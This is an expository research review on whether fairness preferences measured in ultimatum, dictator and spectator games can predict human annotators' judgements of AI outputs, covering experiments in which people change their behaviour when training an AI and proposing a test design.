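Annotators know that a developer will use their answers to train a system, whereas players in an ordinary fairness game only have to think about who gets how much. If people choose differently when they believe a machine is learning from them, a fairness weight measured in an ordinary game may not describe how they choose as annotators.

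### Rejecting offers to teach a proposer

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people on Prolific play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game, accepting or rejecting an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10 in each round. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session, and showed them a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 also expected a follow-up session but were told nothing about training. A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who were told that only other participants would meet the AI they trained.

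The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less often the trainers accepted offers than the control group did. The figures are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | Trainers | Who would meet the AI | Unfair offers ($1–3) | Fair offers ($4–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | The trainer | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Second | 127 | The trainer | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second | 107 | Other participants | 0.69 | 0.29 |

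All three groups of trainers rejected significantly more unfair offers than the control group, though the groups' rejection rates overlapped a lot. If rejection rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainer would reject more unfair offers than a randomly chosen control participant about 60 percent of the time in the first experiment and just under 70 percent in the second.

The drop in acceptance of fair offers in the second experiment came mainly from offers of $4, which is less than half the money. Trainers accepted $5 and $6 about as often as everyone else, so they seem to have raised the lowest offer they would take instead of rejecting offers carelessly.

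A one-dollar change in that threshold greatly changes a fairness weight. Suppose Iris normally accepts $3 and rejects $2. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, her α, the weight on having less than the other person, is between 0.33 and 0.75. If she rejects $3 and accepts $4 when she thinks she is training an AI, her α is between 0.75 and 2. The offers and payoffs are the same in both cases, and the formula has no term for what she thinks the AI will learn from her answer.

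Players gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the university's account of the research, says that fairness cost players a few dollars. But in the 2023 experiments, people received only 5 percent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers lost five cents on average. This makes the task a little more like annotation, where choosing one output over another costs nothing, but it leaves open whether people would still teach an AI fairness if it cost them a lot of money.

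### Why trainers reject more

Trainers who expected to face the AI in the follow-up session had a selfish reason to reject low offers, because teaching it to offer more could raise their own pay. That session paid 15 percent of earnings instead of 5 percent. But people who trained an AI for others rejected unfair offers at about the same rate. The data rule out a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups, so self-interest can explain at most part of the shift.

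In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Trainers again played to make the AI's proposals fairer, whether or not they could benefit. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a version in which trainers learned that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI and still behaved in much the same way.

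That version counts against the idea that trainers wanted to protect later players, because there were none. The trainers may still have cared about what the AI learned, or the mention of training may have made them think about how a person ought to play.

The webcam icon could also have made trainers feel watched, which would be scrutiny in Levitt and List's sense. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, trainers still gave up money to make the AI fairer when the researchers removed the icon. The icon is therefore unlikely to explain their behaviour, but they still knew that somebody would record and use their answers. An experiment can hardly remove that knowledge without also removing the training purpose.

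The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out people's existing tendency to reject unfair offers without much thought about the consequences. Players also had to guess how the AI would learn. An AI that copied people's sense of fairness would learn something different from a rejection than one that maximised its own winnings, and the researchers did not say which kind they meant. Annotators usually have guidelines that remove some of this uncertainty.

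Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the incentive in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* to find out whether trainers deliberate. In three experiments, people trained an AI that would respond to offers in a follow-up session, made either by themselves or by other participants. A trainer who will later make offers to the AI does best if it learns to accept $1, because the trainer can then keep $9. Such a trainer would earn more both now and later by accepting every unfair offer, but trainers still rejected unfair offers.

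The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when training an AI. The result is good evidence that trainers are not simply maximising their income, but weaker evidence about how they think, because someone who decides after long deliberation that an AI should refuse unfair offers could reject the same offers as someone acting on impulse.

### Dictators who train an algorithm

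Rejecting an offer in an ultimatum game also punishes the proposer, so a dictator game is a cleaner test of whether people become more generous when an algorithm learns from them.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an online experiment in which participants first earned 1,200 points by finding sequences of digits in a grid. The researchers then paired them and made one member of each pair the dictator. The dictator chose 30 times between two divisions of points, with 100 points worth one euro. As in other allocation tasks, the choices varied the total, the amount of inequality and whether the dictator was ahead or behind. A random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, used the 30 choices to predict the dictator's 31st, and this prediction determined a further payment to the pair.

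Klockmann and colleagues varied whom the algorithm would affect and whether the dictator could end up on the receiving end.

| Treatment | What differed |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The algorithm decided only for the current pair |
| Externality | The choices also provided training data for a later pair |
| Offspring | As in Externality, and the current pair's later income depended on the later pair's earnings |
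| Switch | As in Baseline, but with a 50 percent chance that dictator and receiver swapped payoffs from the algorithm's decision |
| Offspring Switch | As in Offspring, but with a 50 percent chance that dictator and receiver swapped their later income |

Neither telling dictators about the later pair nor linking their income to that pair's earnings changed their behaviour. In Offspring Switch, however, they chose equal divisions significantly more often. They also chose the option with the larger total more often, even when it reduced their own immediate payoff.

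Self-interest explains part of this. Suppose one option gives the dictator 600 points and the receiver 200, and the other gives each of them 500. A selfish dictator whose role is fixed wants the algorithm to learn to choose the first. If the two have an even chance of swapping places, the first option is worth 400 points on average to the dictator and the second 500, so a selfish dictator has a reason to teach the algorithm to choose the equal split. Klockmann and colleagues found that behaviour changed by more than such calculations can explain. They suggest that being unsure of their future position helps people look beyond their immediate interests.

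Choices did not change in the Externality treatment, but people in the ultimatum experiments rejected more unfair offers even when only others would meet the AI. Different comparison groups may explain this apparent contradiction. Treiman and colleagues' control group knew nothing about training, whereas every dictator in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, including those in Baseline, knew that an algorithm would learn from their choices. The closest comparison in the ultimatum experiments is between people who trained an AI for themselves and people who trained one for others, and those two groups hardly differed either. Both sets of results make sense if people respond to knowing that they are training something and pay little attention to who else it will affect.

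The difference between the ultimatum and dictator games may also matter, because a responder who has just received a bad offer has more reason than a dictator to teach fairness. Klockmann and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it does, because it had no group unaware of the training.

### Judging a language model's split

The players in these experiments made the choices themselves, whereas annotators judge what a system has done. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) came closer to what annotators do by asking people to rate other players' decisions. A representative British sample of 1,153 people rated how socially appropriate it was for a dictator to give each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. Half rated a human dictator, and half rated a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

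The four possible answers had scores from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The table shows how much lower the average rating was when the language model decided.

| Amount given | Lower rating for the language model |
|---|---|
| £0 | 0.10 |
| £2 | 0.17 |
| £4 | 0.21 |
| £5 | 0.20 |
| £7 | 0.10 |
| £10 | −0.07 |

Both groups rated the equal split highest. The language model received significantly lower ratings for every gift from £0 to £7, but the differences were modest. A drop of 0.2 would result if three people in ten lowered their answer by one step.

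Niszczota and Antoniou stress that the drop was larger for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient. But the drop for the equal split was also about twice as large as the drop for giving nothing. People who only held the model to a stricter standard of fairness would have no reason to mark down an equal split, so some of the drop probably reflects disapproval of delegating the decision at all. Giving nothing may also have dropped less because it had less room to fall.

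This disapproval would hardly affect preference annotation, where both outputs usually come from a machine. The ratings for giving £4 and £5 dropped by almost the same amount, so the gap between them was about as wide for the model as for a person. The gap between giving nothing and giving half was, if anything, slightly narrower for the model. These ratings provide no evidence that people comparing two splits would favour the equal one more strongly because a language model proposed it.

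In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They judged rejections by a language model about as appropriate as rejections by a person. They found it more acceptable for a person to reject an offer from the model than one from another person, but the difference was clear only for offers of six or more out of ten. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the largest difference for low offers. Perhaps rejecting a generous offer seems less ungracious when it comes from a program.

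The standard for low offers was about the same for people and machines. This fits the 2023 ultimatum experiments, in which players accepted offers from the AI about as often as offers from other participants. It fits less well with *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), which found that people more often made decisions that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI than when it was a human, in all five games studied, including the ultimatum game.

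The ratings also provide little information about individuals. Niszczota and Antoniou paid raters a bonus for matching the most common answer in their own group, which is a good way to find a shared norm but gives raters a reason to hide unusual opinions. After accounting for the split and the type of dictator, about 30 percent of the remaining variation came from differences in raters' overall leniency, which cancel out in a comparison. The raters did not play a game for money themselves, so their judgements could not be compared with a fairness weight.

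### The same person with and without the purpose

To learn whether an ordinary game ranks annotators correctly, researchers would have to observe the same people playing with and without being told that their choices train an AI. Treiman and colleagues' 2024 studies come closest to this. The researchers invited participants back, two or three days later according to Government Technology, and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had previously trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers as they had before.

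Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent, or have decided in the first session what a decent offer was and kept to it. Whatever the cause, because the behaviour persisted, the second session does not show how these people would have played if they had never trained an AI. Even if everyone ranked the same in both sessions, that could just mean that the effect of training had lasted.

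Persistence could also make the results of a fairness game harder to interpret when the players are working annotators, who have been training AI systems for months. Their answers might already include the shift, even if the instructions never mentioned AI. But the researchers observed persistence only over a few days and in the same game, which does not show that comparing chatbot responses changes how someone treats ultimatum offers.

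Some evidence suggests that the shift varies between people. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), most participants agreed to let their answers train an AI but chose not to read how it would use them. They played much like participants who knew nothing about training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and the two changed behaviour similarly.

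The researchers conclude that disclosure changes behaviour only when people engage with it. That may be right, but people who choose to read the disclosure may already care more about fairness and might have rejected more offers anyway. Randomly varying the length of the explanation does not remove this problem, because participants still decide how closely to read it.

A ranking could stay largely intact even if some people shift more than others. If half of all people raise their rejection score by 1.3 standard deviations when they learn about the training, and the other half do not change, the average rises by 0.65, about as much as in the second ultimatum experiment. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between scores with and without knowledge of the training is 0.84 if the people who shift are a random half, and 0.78 if they are the half who rejected least before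 learning about it. Noise and ties would lower both correlations. Still, the average shift is no reason to assume that an ordinary game would misrank annotators.

Measuring the real correlation would take two sessions. Participants would have to play the ordinary game first and learn about the AI only in the second session, because the effect of training persists. A control group would play the ordinary game both times to show how much participants' rank order changes with time alone.

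## Whether a fairness weight can predict judgements of AI outputs

No published study appears to have used people's allocation choices to predict their judgements of AI outputs. Of the few that come close, some recorded how people divide money and what they think of an AI, and others recorded which AI people prefer but not how those people treat others.

### The nearest studies

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make choices in nine problems, four of them dictator games. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, in fact GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a busy user, and earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction. People who gave more in the dictator games tended to predict that the chatbot would give more, with correlations of about 0.35 to 0.49 across the four games.

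People might have repeated their own answers, so the researchers also asked for predictions about a dictator game that no participant had played. Gifts in the other dictator games accounted for 11 to 18 percent of the variation in these predictions (correlations of 0.32 to 0.43), while choices about risky bets accounted for only 1 to 4 percent. So the link seems specific to giving, and not just a habit of entering high numbers.

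However, expecting a chatbot to act a certain way is different from judging that it should. Someone who keeps everything may expect the chatbot to do the same and still think it ought to share. When He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict what humans would choose, the link to people's own choices was slightly stronger on average, so the link may have little to do with AI. Participants also made their choices and predictions in a single session of about 13 minutes.

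Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, collected most of the data needed for a better test. Each of their 1,500 participants completed ten tasks from a set of 30 that included a dictator game and a decision about redistribution. Those who chatted with an AI before deciding also rated how useful and enjoyable it was. But they were rating advice about their own decisions, and the researchers used the ratings to find out whether people want more flattery. The data might still show whether generous people value different advice.

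Two other studies recorded preferences between AI systems. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people collected points in a computer game with two AI partners, one after the other, and chose the partner they preferred. The gap between the player's score and the AI's affected the choice, but neither score had a clear effect by itself. People disliked a gap more when the AI finished ahead than when it finished behind. This looks like Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α larger than β. But the players were comparing the AI's score with their own, which an annotator does not do, and the estimates describe the group as a whole. Partners that stayed out of the player's way also tended to produce closer scores, so people may have chosen them for that behaviour rather than for the smaller gap.

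*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) found that people preferred AI partners trained to value the other player's reward over selfish ones. It explained these preferences by the game scores and by how warm and competent the partners seemed. The study varied the weight that the AI's training gave to the other player's reward, but a test of fairness weights needs to measure how much the human participants care about others.

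Existing annotation datasets are unlikely to fill the gap. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure anything about annotators beyond demographics such as age and gender.

### A fairness weight for spectators

The usual weights concern gaps between oneself and someone else, which an annotator judging outputs does not face. For a spectator, a simple alternative is

V = a + b − γ · |a − b|

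where a and b are the amounts that two other people receive. The spectator values the total and subtracts γ times the gap between them.

Suppose a user asks a model how to divide some money between two relatives. One output proposes 500 each, and the other proposes 700 and 400. The equal split has a lower total because it would require selling something at a loss. The equal split is worth 1,000 to the spectator and the unequal one 1,100 − 300γ, so the spectator prefers the equal split if γ is above 1/3.

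At γ = 0, the spectator cares only about the total. At γ = 1, the formula reduces to twice the smaller amount, so the spectator cares only about the person who gets less. Above 1, the spectator would destroy some of the richer person's money even if the poorer person gained nothing. Most people's γ should therefore lie between 0 and 1.

Researchers can estimate γ as they estimate β, by varying how much of the total is lost when it is split equally. If the same spectator would choose 700 and 400 over 450 each, then 1,100 − 300γ exceeds 900, so γ is below 2/3. Together, the two choices imply that γ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

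The theory does not require γ to equal α or β, or even to correlate with them. Jonas keeps everything in a dictator game but recommends an equal split whenever two other people are involved. Leila gives half and also recommends equal splits for others. They have very different βs and the same γ, so an ordinary game would show a difference between two annotators who judge alike. The best reason to expect some correlation is that the Danish population study found a weak association between aversion to being ahead and support for redistribution, which is partly a spectator's judgement.

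### Accuracy, style and the probability of a choice

Annotators judge whole outputs, and the proposed division is only one part of them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes an annotator's preference as a function equal to 1 if they prefer one response, −1 if they prefer the other and 0 if they are indifferent. With only the division to consider, everyone whose γ is above 1/3 would then choose the equal split every time. Real annotators also respond to accuracy and style, and they are inconsistent. Both can be added by using the standard reward-model formula with

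d = (V₁ − V₂)/100 + (q₁ − q₂)

where q is the quality of the text, and 100 units of money count as much as one point of quality. This exchange rate is an assumption, and in practice researchers would have to estimate it.

Style alone can considerably affect people's judgements. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally with a human's annotations and an AI's when rating them sentence by sentence, but 43.9 percent preferred the AI's overall and 23.4 percent the human's. The paper suggests that the AI's annotations were more coherent and better formatted. Among participants with a preference, 65 percent chose the AI's, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.63 points.

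In the example of the two relatives, d equals 3γ − 1 plus the difference in quality. The table shows the probability that an annotator chooses the equal split.

| γ | Texts equally good | Equal split worse in style (−0.63) | Equal split contains a serious error (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| 2/3 | 73% | 59% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 80% | 27% |

γ makes a large difference when the texts are equally good, but much less difference when one contains a serious error, because nearly everyone rejects the faulty output.

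If neither output affects who gets what, as with two answers about the South African president, V₁ − V₂ is zero and the annotator's choice does not depend on γ. The effect of γ on a whole dataset therefore depends on how many pairs have distributional content, such as advice about wages, inheritances or shared bills. If one pair in 20 has such content and knowing γ raises accuracy on those pairs by five percentage points, overall accuracy rises by a quarter of a percentage point.

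Even pairs of outputs that concern a division may offer little contrast. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the allocations that people and models choose for others. In one problem where equality conflicted with other goals, the equal allocation was the most common human answer, at 32.6 percent. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Newer models may behave differently. But if a model almost never proposes the equal division, annotators comparing two of its outputs will rarely be able to choose it, so researchers would have to write some of the outputs themselves.

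### Different ideals, same weight

The formula for γ assumes that the fairest gap is zero. Many people disagree, especially when one person has worked harder than the other. A more general version subtracts γ times the distance between the actual gap and the gap the spectator considers fair.

Suppose one output splits 1,000 equally between two colleagues and another gives 650 to the one who did more work and 350 to the other. An egalitarian values the first at 1,000 and the second at 1,000 − 300γ, where γ is the fairness weight. A meritocrat who thinks a gap of 300 is fair reverses these values. A higher γ therefore makes the egalitarian more likely to choose the equal split and the meritocrat less likely. If half the annotators hold each ideal and γ is distributed the same way in both halves, γ will not correlate with choosing the equal split, even though every annotator chooses on fairness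 alone.

Economists developed spectator experiments to study these ideals. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), for instance, used them in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* to compare Americans with Norwegians. Participants decided whether to redistribute money between two workers when either luck or performance had determined who received it. Americans and Norwegians differed in their views of what is fair but gave similar importance to efficiency. A single measure of how much inequality each person accepts would not have separated fairness views from the importance given to efficiency.

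According to Fehr and Wu, most designs cannot identify both the fairness ideal a person holds and how much weight they give it relative to self-interest. Spectator experiments remove self-interest, so they reveal the ideal but not how much someone would give up to uphold it. In stakeholder experiments, a person who departs from an equal split may hold the egalitarian ideal weakly, hold a different ideal or be acting strategically. Fehr and Wu recommend observing the same people as both spectators and stakeholders, and estimating the ideal and its weight together.

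To predict annotators' judgements, a developer needs to know which division they consider fair and how much fairness matters to them compared with accuracy and style. The developer does not need to know how much income they would sacrifice for fairness, because annotation does not involve that trade-off. A spectator task can measure directly which division they consider fair and, if prices are varied, how much they weigh fairness against the total payout. Measuring how much they weigh it against the quality of the text would require judgements of outputs.

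Fehr and Wu add that people judge procedures as well as results. An unwelcome outcome can seem legitimate to people if they are heard, treated neutrally or given an adequate explanation. An egalitarian might therefore accept an output that explains why one colleague should get 650, even if they would reject the same division in an allocation task with no explanation.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), people judged the fairness of allocations in which they had a share. The size of their own share best predicted their answers about whether they got enough, while how their share compared with others' best predicted their answers about envy. An annotator could likewise weigh different considerations when asked which output is "fairer" than when asked which is "more helpful".

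### What a correlation of 0.14 would buy

Studies that compared the same people's behaviour in laboratory games and in the field found an average correlation of 0.14. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure for annotators, but it is a useful benchmark.

If a fairness weight predicted annotators' judgements as well as it predicts field behaviour, it would account for 2 percent of the variation in them, and using it to rank two annotators would give the correct order about 54.5 percent of the time. A study would need about 400 annotators to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation.

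The weight is even less useful for guessing individual choices than these figures suggest. Suppose the underlying preference for the equal split follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.14 with the weight. If annotators are evenly divided over a pair, guesses based on the weight are right 54.5 percent of the time. But if 70 percent choose the equal split, the best guess without any personal information is that every annotator will choose it. An annotator's weight would have to be 3.7 standard deviations below average to change that guess, which happens for about one person in 10,000. The probability of choosing the equal split still rises from 65 percent for someone one standard deviation below average to 75 percent for someone one above. A developer could use that difference to model disagreement, but not to predict individual choices.

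A small correlation matters more for a pool of annotators than for any one of them. If the pool's average fairness weight is one standard deviation above the public's, about 56 percent of the pool would choose the equal split in a pair of outputs that divides the public evenly. With 1,000 annotators, that is a clear majority, and the standard reward model would learn it as a preference.

A developer can count annotators' votes without measuring their fairness weights, so the weights are useful only for estimating how people who have not annotated would vote. Representative surveys have measured the distribution of fairness weights in some countries. If annotators were less averse to inequality than the public, as Zurich students were less averse than other Swiss adults, the developer could give more influence to annotators with higher fairness weights. This would work only if annotators judge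 outputs as members of the public with the same fairness weights would. A correlation between fairness weights and votes among annotators does not establish that, because annotators also differ from the public in age, income and experience with AI.

### A two-minute questionnaire

Running 20 paid allocation tasks with every annotator would be slow and fairly expensive. *Measuring Hearts and Minds* (Epper and Mitrouchev, 2025) offers a cheaper six-item survey module on inequality aversion and altruism that takes less than two minutes. Respondents say how they would divide money with an anonymous person in one item, and whether they generally share without expecting anything in return in another.

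To build the module, they gave 502 American adults 20 paid allocation tasks and 34 candidate questions. They trained a machine-learning model on 402 participants to predict fairness weights from the answers, kept the most informative questions and tested the result on the other 100. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated weights was 0.40 for α and 0.59 for β. With only 100 people in the test, the true correlation for β could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.70. The module also sorted 60 of the 100 into the right type (selfish, inequality-averse or altruistic), while calling everyone selfish would have been right for 43.

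Using the module instead of paid tasks would reduce predictive power somewhat. If β has a correlation of 0.14 with annotators' judgements and the module is related to those judgements only through β, the module's correlation with them will be 0.59 × 0.14, or 0.08. Detecting that correlation would take about 1,150 annotators.

But the module may measure something the paid tasks don't. In Epper and Mitrouchev's data, the module scores accounted for 4.8 percent of the variation in support for redistribution and 5.1 percent of the variation in volunteering, compared with 1.5 and 2.0 percent for the paid weights. Epper and Mitrouchev suggest that the scores contain less noise or capture people's views on fairness more directly. People may also answer similar survey questions in a consistent way. Any of these could help the module predict annotations, which are also unpaid opinions.

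The main drawback is that all six items concern the respondent's own money or willingness to give. None covers a division between two other people, so the module has the same limitation as α and β. A few spectator questions would be easy to add, but they would first need to be validated against paid spectator tasks. Respondents may also be confused by the existing item on whether they would sacrifice a large part of their income to slightly reduce the income of people who are worse off.

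### A test that could settle the matter

A convincing test would observe the same annotators in three sessions, perhaps two weeks apart.

| Session | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First | Paid stakeholder and spectator tasks, with earned and unearned money; the survey module; questions on age, schooling and politics | Measure weights, ideals and the baseline |
| Second | The same paid tasks again | Measure reliability |
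| Third | 80 pairs of AI outputs, half with distributional content, some shown twice | Measure judgements and their consistency |

The researchers should not mention AI until the third session, because the effect of training an AI can persist. They would then tell a random half of the annotators that their answers will train a system and the other half that they will not. Both halves would get the same guidelines. Each proposed division should appear in a polished text for some annotators and a plain one for others, so that the researchers can tell a preference for equality from a preference for good writing.

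Participants should also complete the allocation tasks without help from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice brought people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If annotators consulted a chatbot, their fairness weights could become more alike and so less informative. Some may be tempted to, since 11 percent of He and colleagues' participants copied text from the study's pages at least once, though not necessarily into a chatbot.

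With 1,200 annotators, the researchers could detect a correlation as small as 0.08. With 600 people in each half, they could reliably detect a difference between the two halves' correlations only if it was about 0.16 or larger. People who drop out could also bias the result. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, over half the annotators had not taken the earlier survey on attitudes to AI, and their accuracy resembled that of the respondents who liked AI more.

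The researchers would fit a model to four-fifths of the annotators and predict the judgements of the rest. The baseline model would use the outputs and the annotator's demographics, including politics. The researchers would add the stakeholder weights, then the spectator's γ and ideal, and check whether the predicted probabilities improve each time. Counting correct guesses could miss a real effect that leaves nearly every guess unchanged. A second comparison should give the model ten judgements from each new annotator, because a developer could collect those instead of running a game.

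The pairs without distributional content help check whether a fairness weight measures fairness. If the weight predicts judgements only of pairs in which somebody gains or loses, it probably does. If it predicts judgements of the other pairs equally well, it may be picking up carefulness or a taste for long answers. The researchers should register these expectations before they collect data. If γ were reliable but predicted judgements of neither kind of pair, that would be strong evidence against using a fairness weight to predict judgements of AI outputs. If γ predicted judgements and the stakeholder weights did not, fairness would matter to annotators but ordinary games would be the wrong way to measure it.

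### Reasons to expect success or failure

The best reason to expect a fairness weight to predict annotators' judgements is that these may be easier to predict than donations. Whether people donate depends on their income, their habits and who asks them, whereas an annotator can favour the equal split at no cost. Annotators also make many judgements, and averaging these would remove much of the noise in single choices. A spectator task could also closely resemble annotation, and a close resemblance made a large difference when researchers matched a dictator game to a charity collector's request. If the underlying correlation were 0.4, with reliabilities of 0.8 for the game and 0.7 for the averaged judgements, the observed correlation would be 0.30. The results of He and colleagues make such a figure plausible, but only for expectations about what an AI will do.

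A fairness weight may fail to predict judgements of AI outputs because most ordinary annotation probably has little to do with who gets what. When fairness comes up, annotators may hold different ideals, follow the developer's guidelines or care more about a well-written answer. Annotators' political views may also already account for much of what a fairness weight would add. Age and schooling, the other obvious predictors, had only small effects on judgements about comment moderation.

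A handful of trial annotations may measure an annotator's underlying leaning better than even a successful game. If any two judgements of divisions correlate at just 0.05 across people, the total of ten would correlate at 0.59 with that leaning, well above what a game is likely to achieve. The advantage shrinks if annotators are very inconsistent. In PRISM, estimates of the same person's tastes from two halves of their conversations hardly correlated at all. If annotators are that inconsistent, a short game might be the better measure.

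A spectator's γ seems most likely to have a small positive correlation with their judgements of outputs that divide something between people, and little or no correlation with their judgements of other outputs. The ordinary weights α and β would probably predict judgements of the first kind of output less well than γ, and judgements of the second kind no better.
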